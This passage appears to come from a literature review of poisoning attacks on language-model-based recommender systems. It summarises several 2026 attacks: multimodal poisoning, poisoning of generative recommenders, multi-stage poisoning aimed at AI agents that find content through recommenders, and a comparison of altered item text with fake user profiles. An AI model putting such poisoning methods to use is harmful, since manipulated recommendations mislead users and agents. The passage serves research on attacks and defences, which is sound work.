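More recent attacks target newer designs. *VENOMREC* (2026) poisons recommenders built on language models that also process images, and *AlignPoison* (2026) targets recommenders that generate their recommendations instead of scoring every item. *The Like Trap* (2026) targets AI agents that find content through a recommender, and it poisons in several stages as the recommendations change.

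*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) compares text changes alone with text changes plus poisoning by fake user profiles. The attacked systems are language models that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. Changing words or letters in the target item's text did little on its own. Adding random or bandwagon profiles helped modestly and inconsistently, while profiles designed with a surrogate model gave the best results on all three datasets. Every attack in this comparison included altered text, so the results don't show how well the fake profiles would have worked alone.
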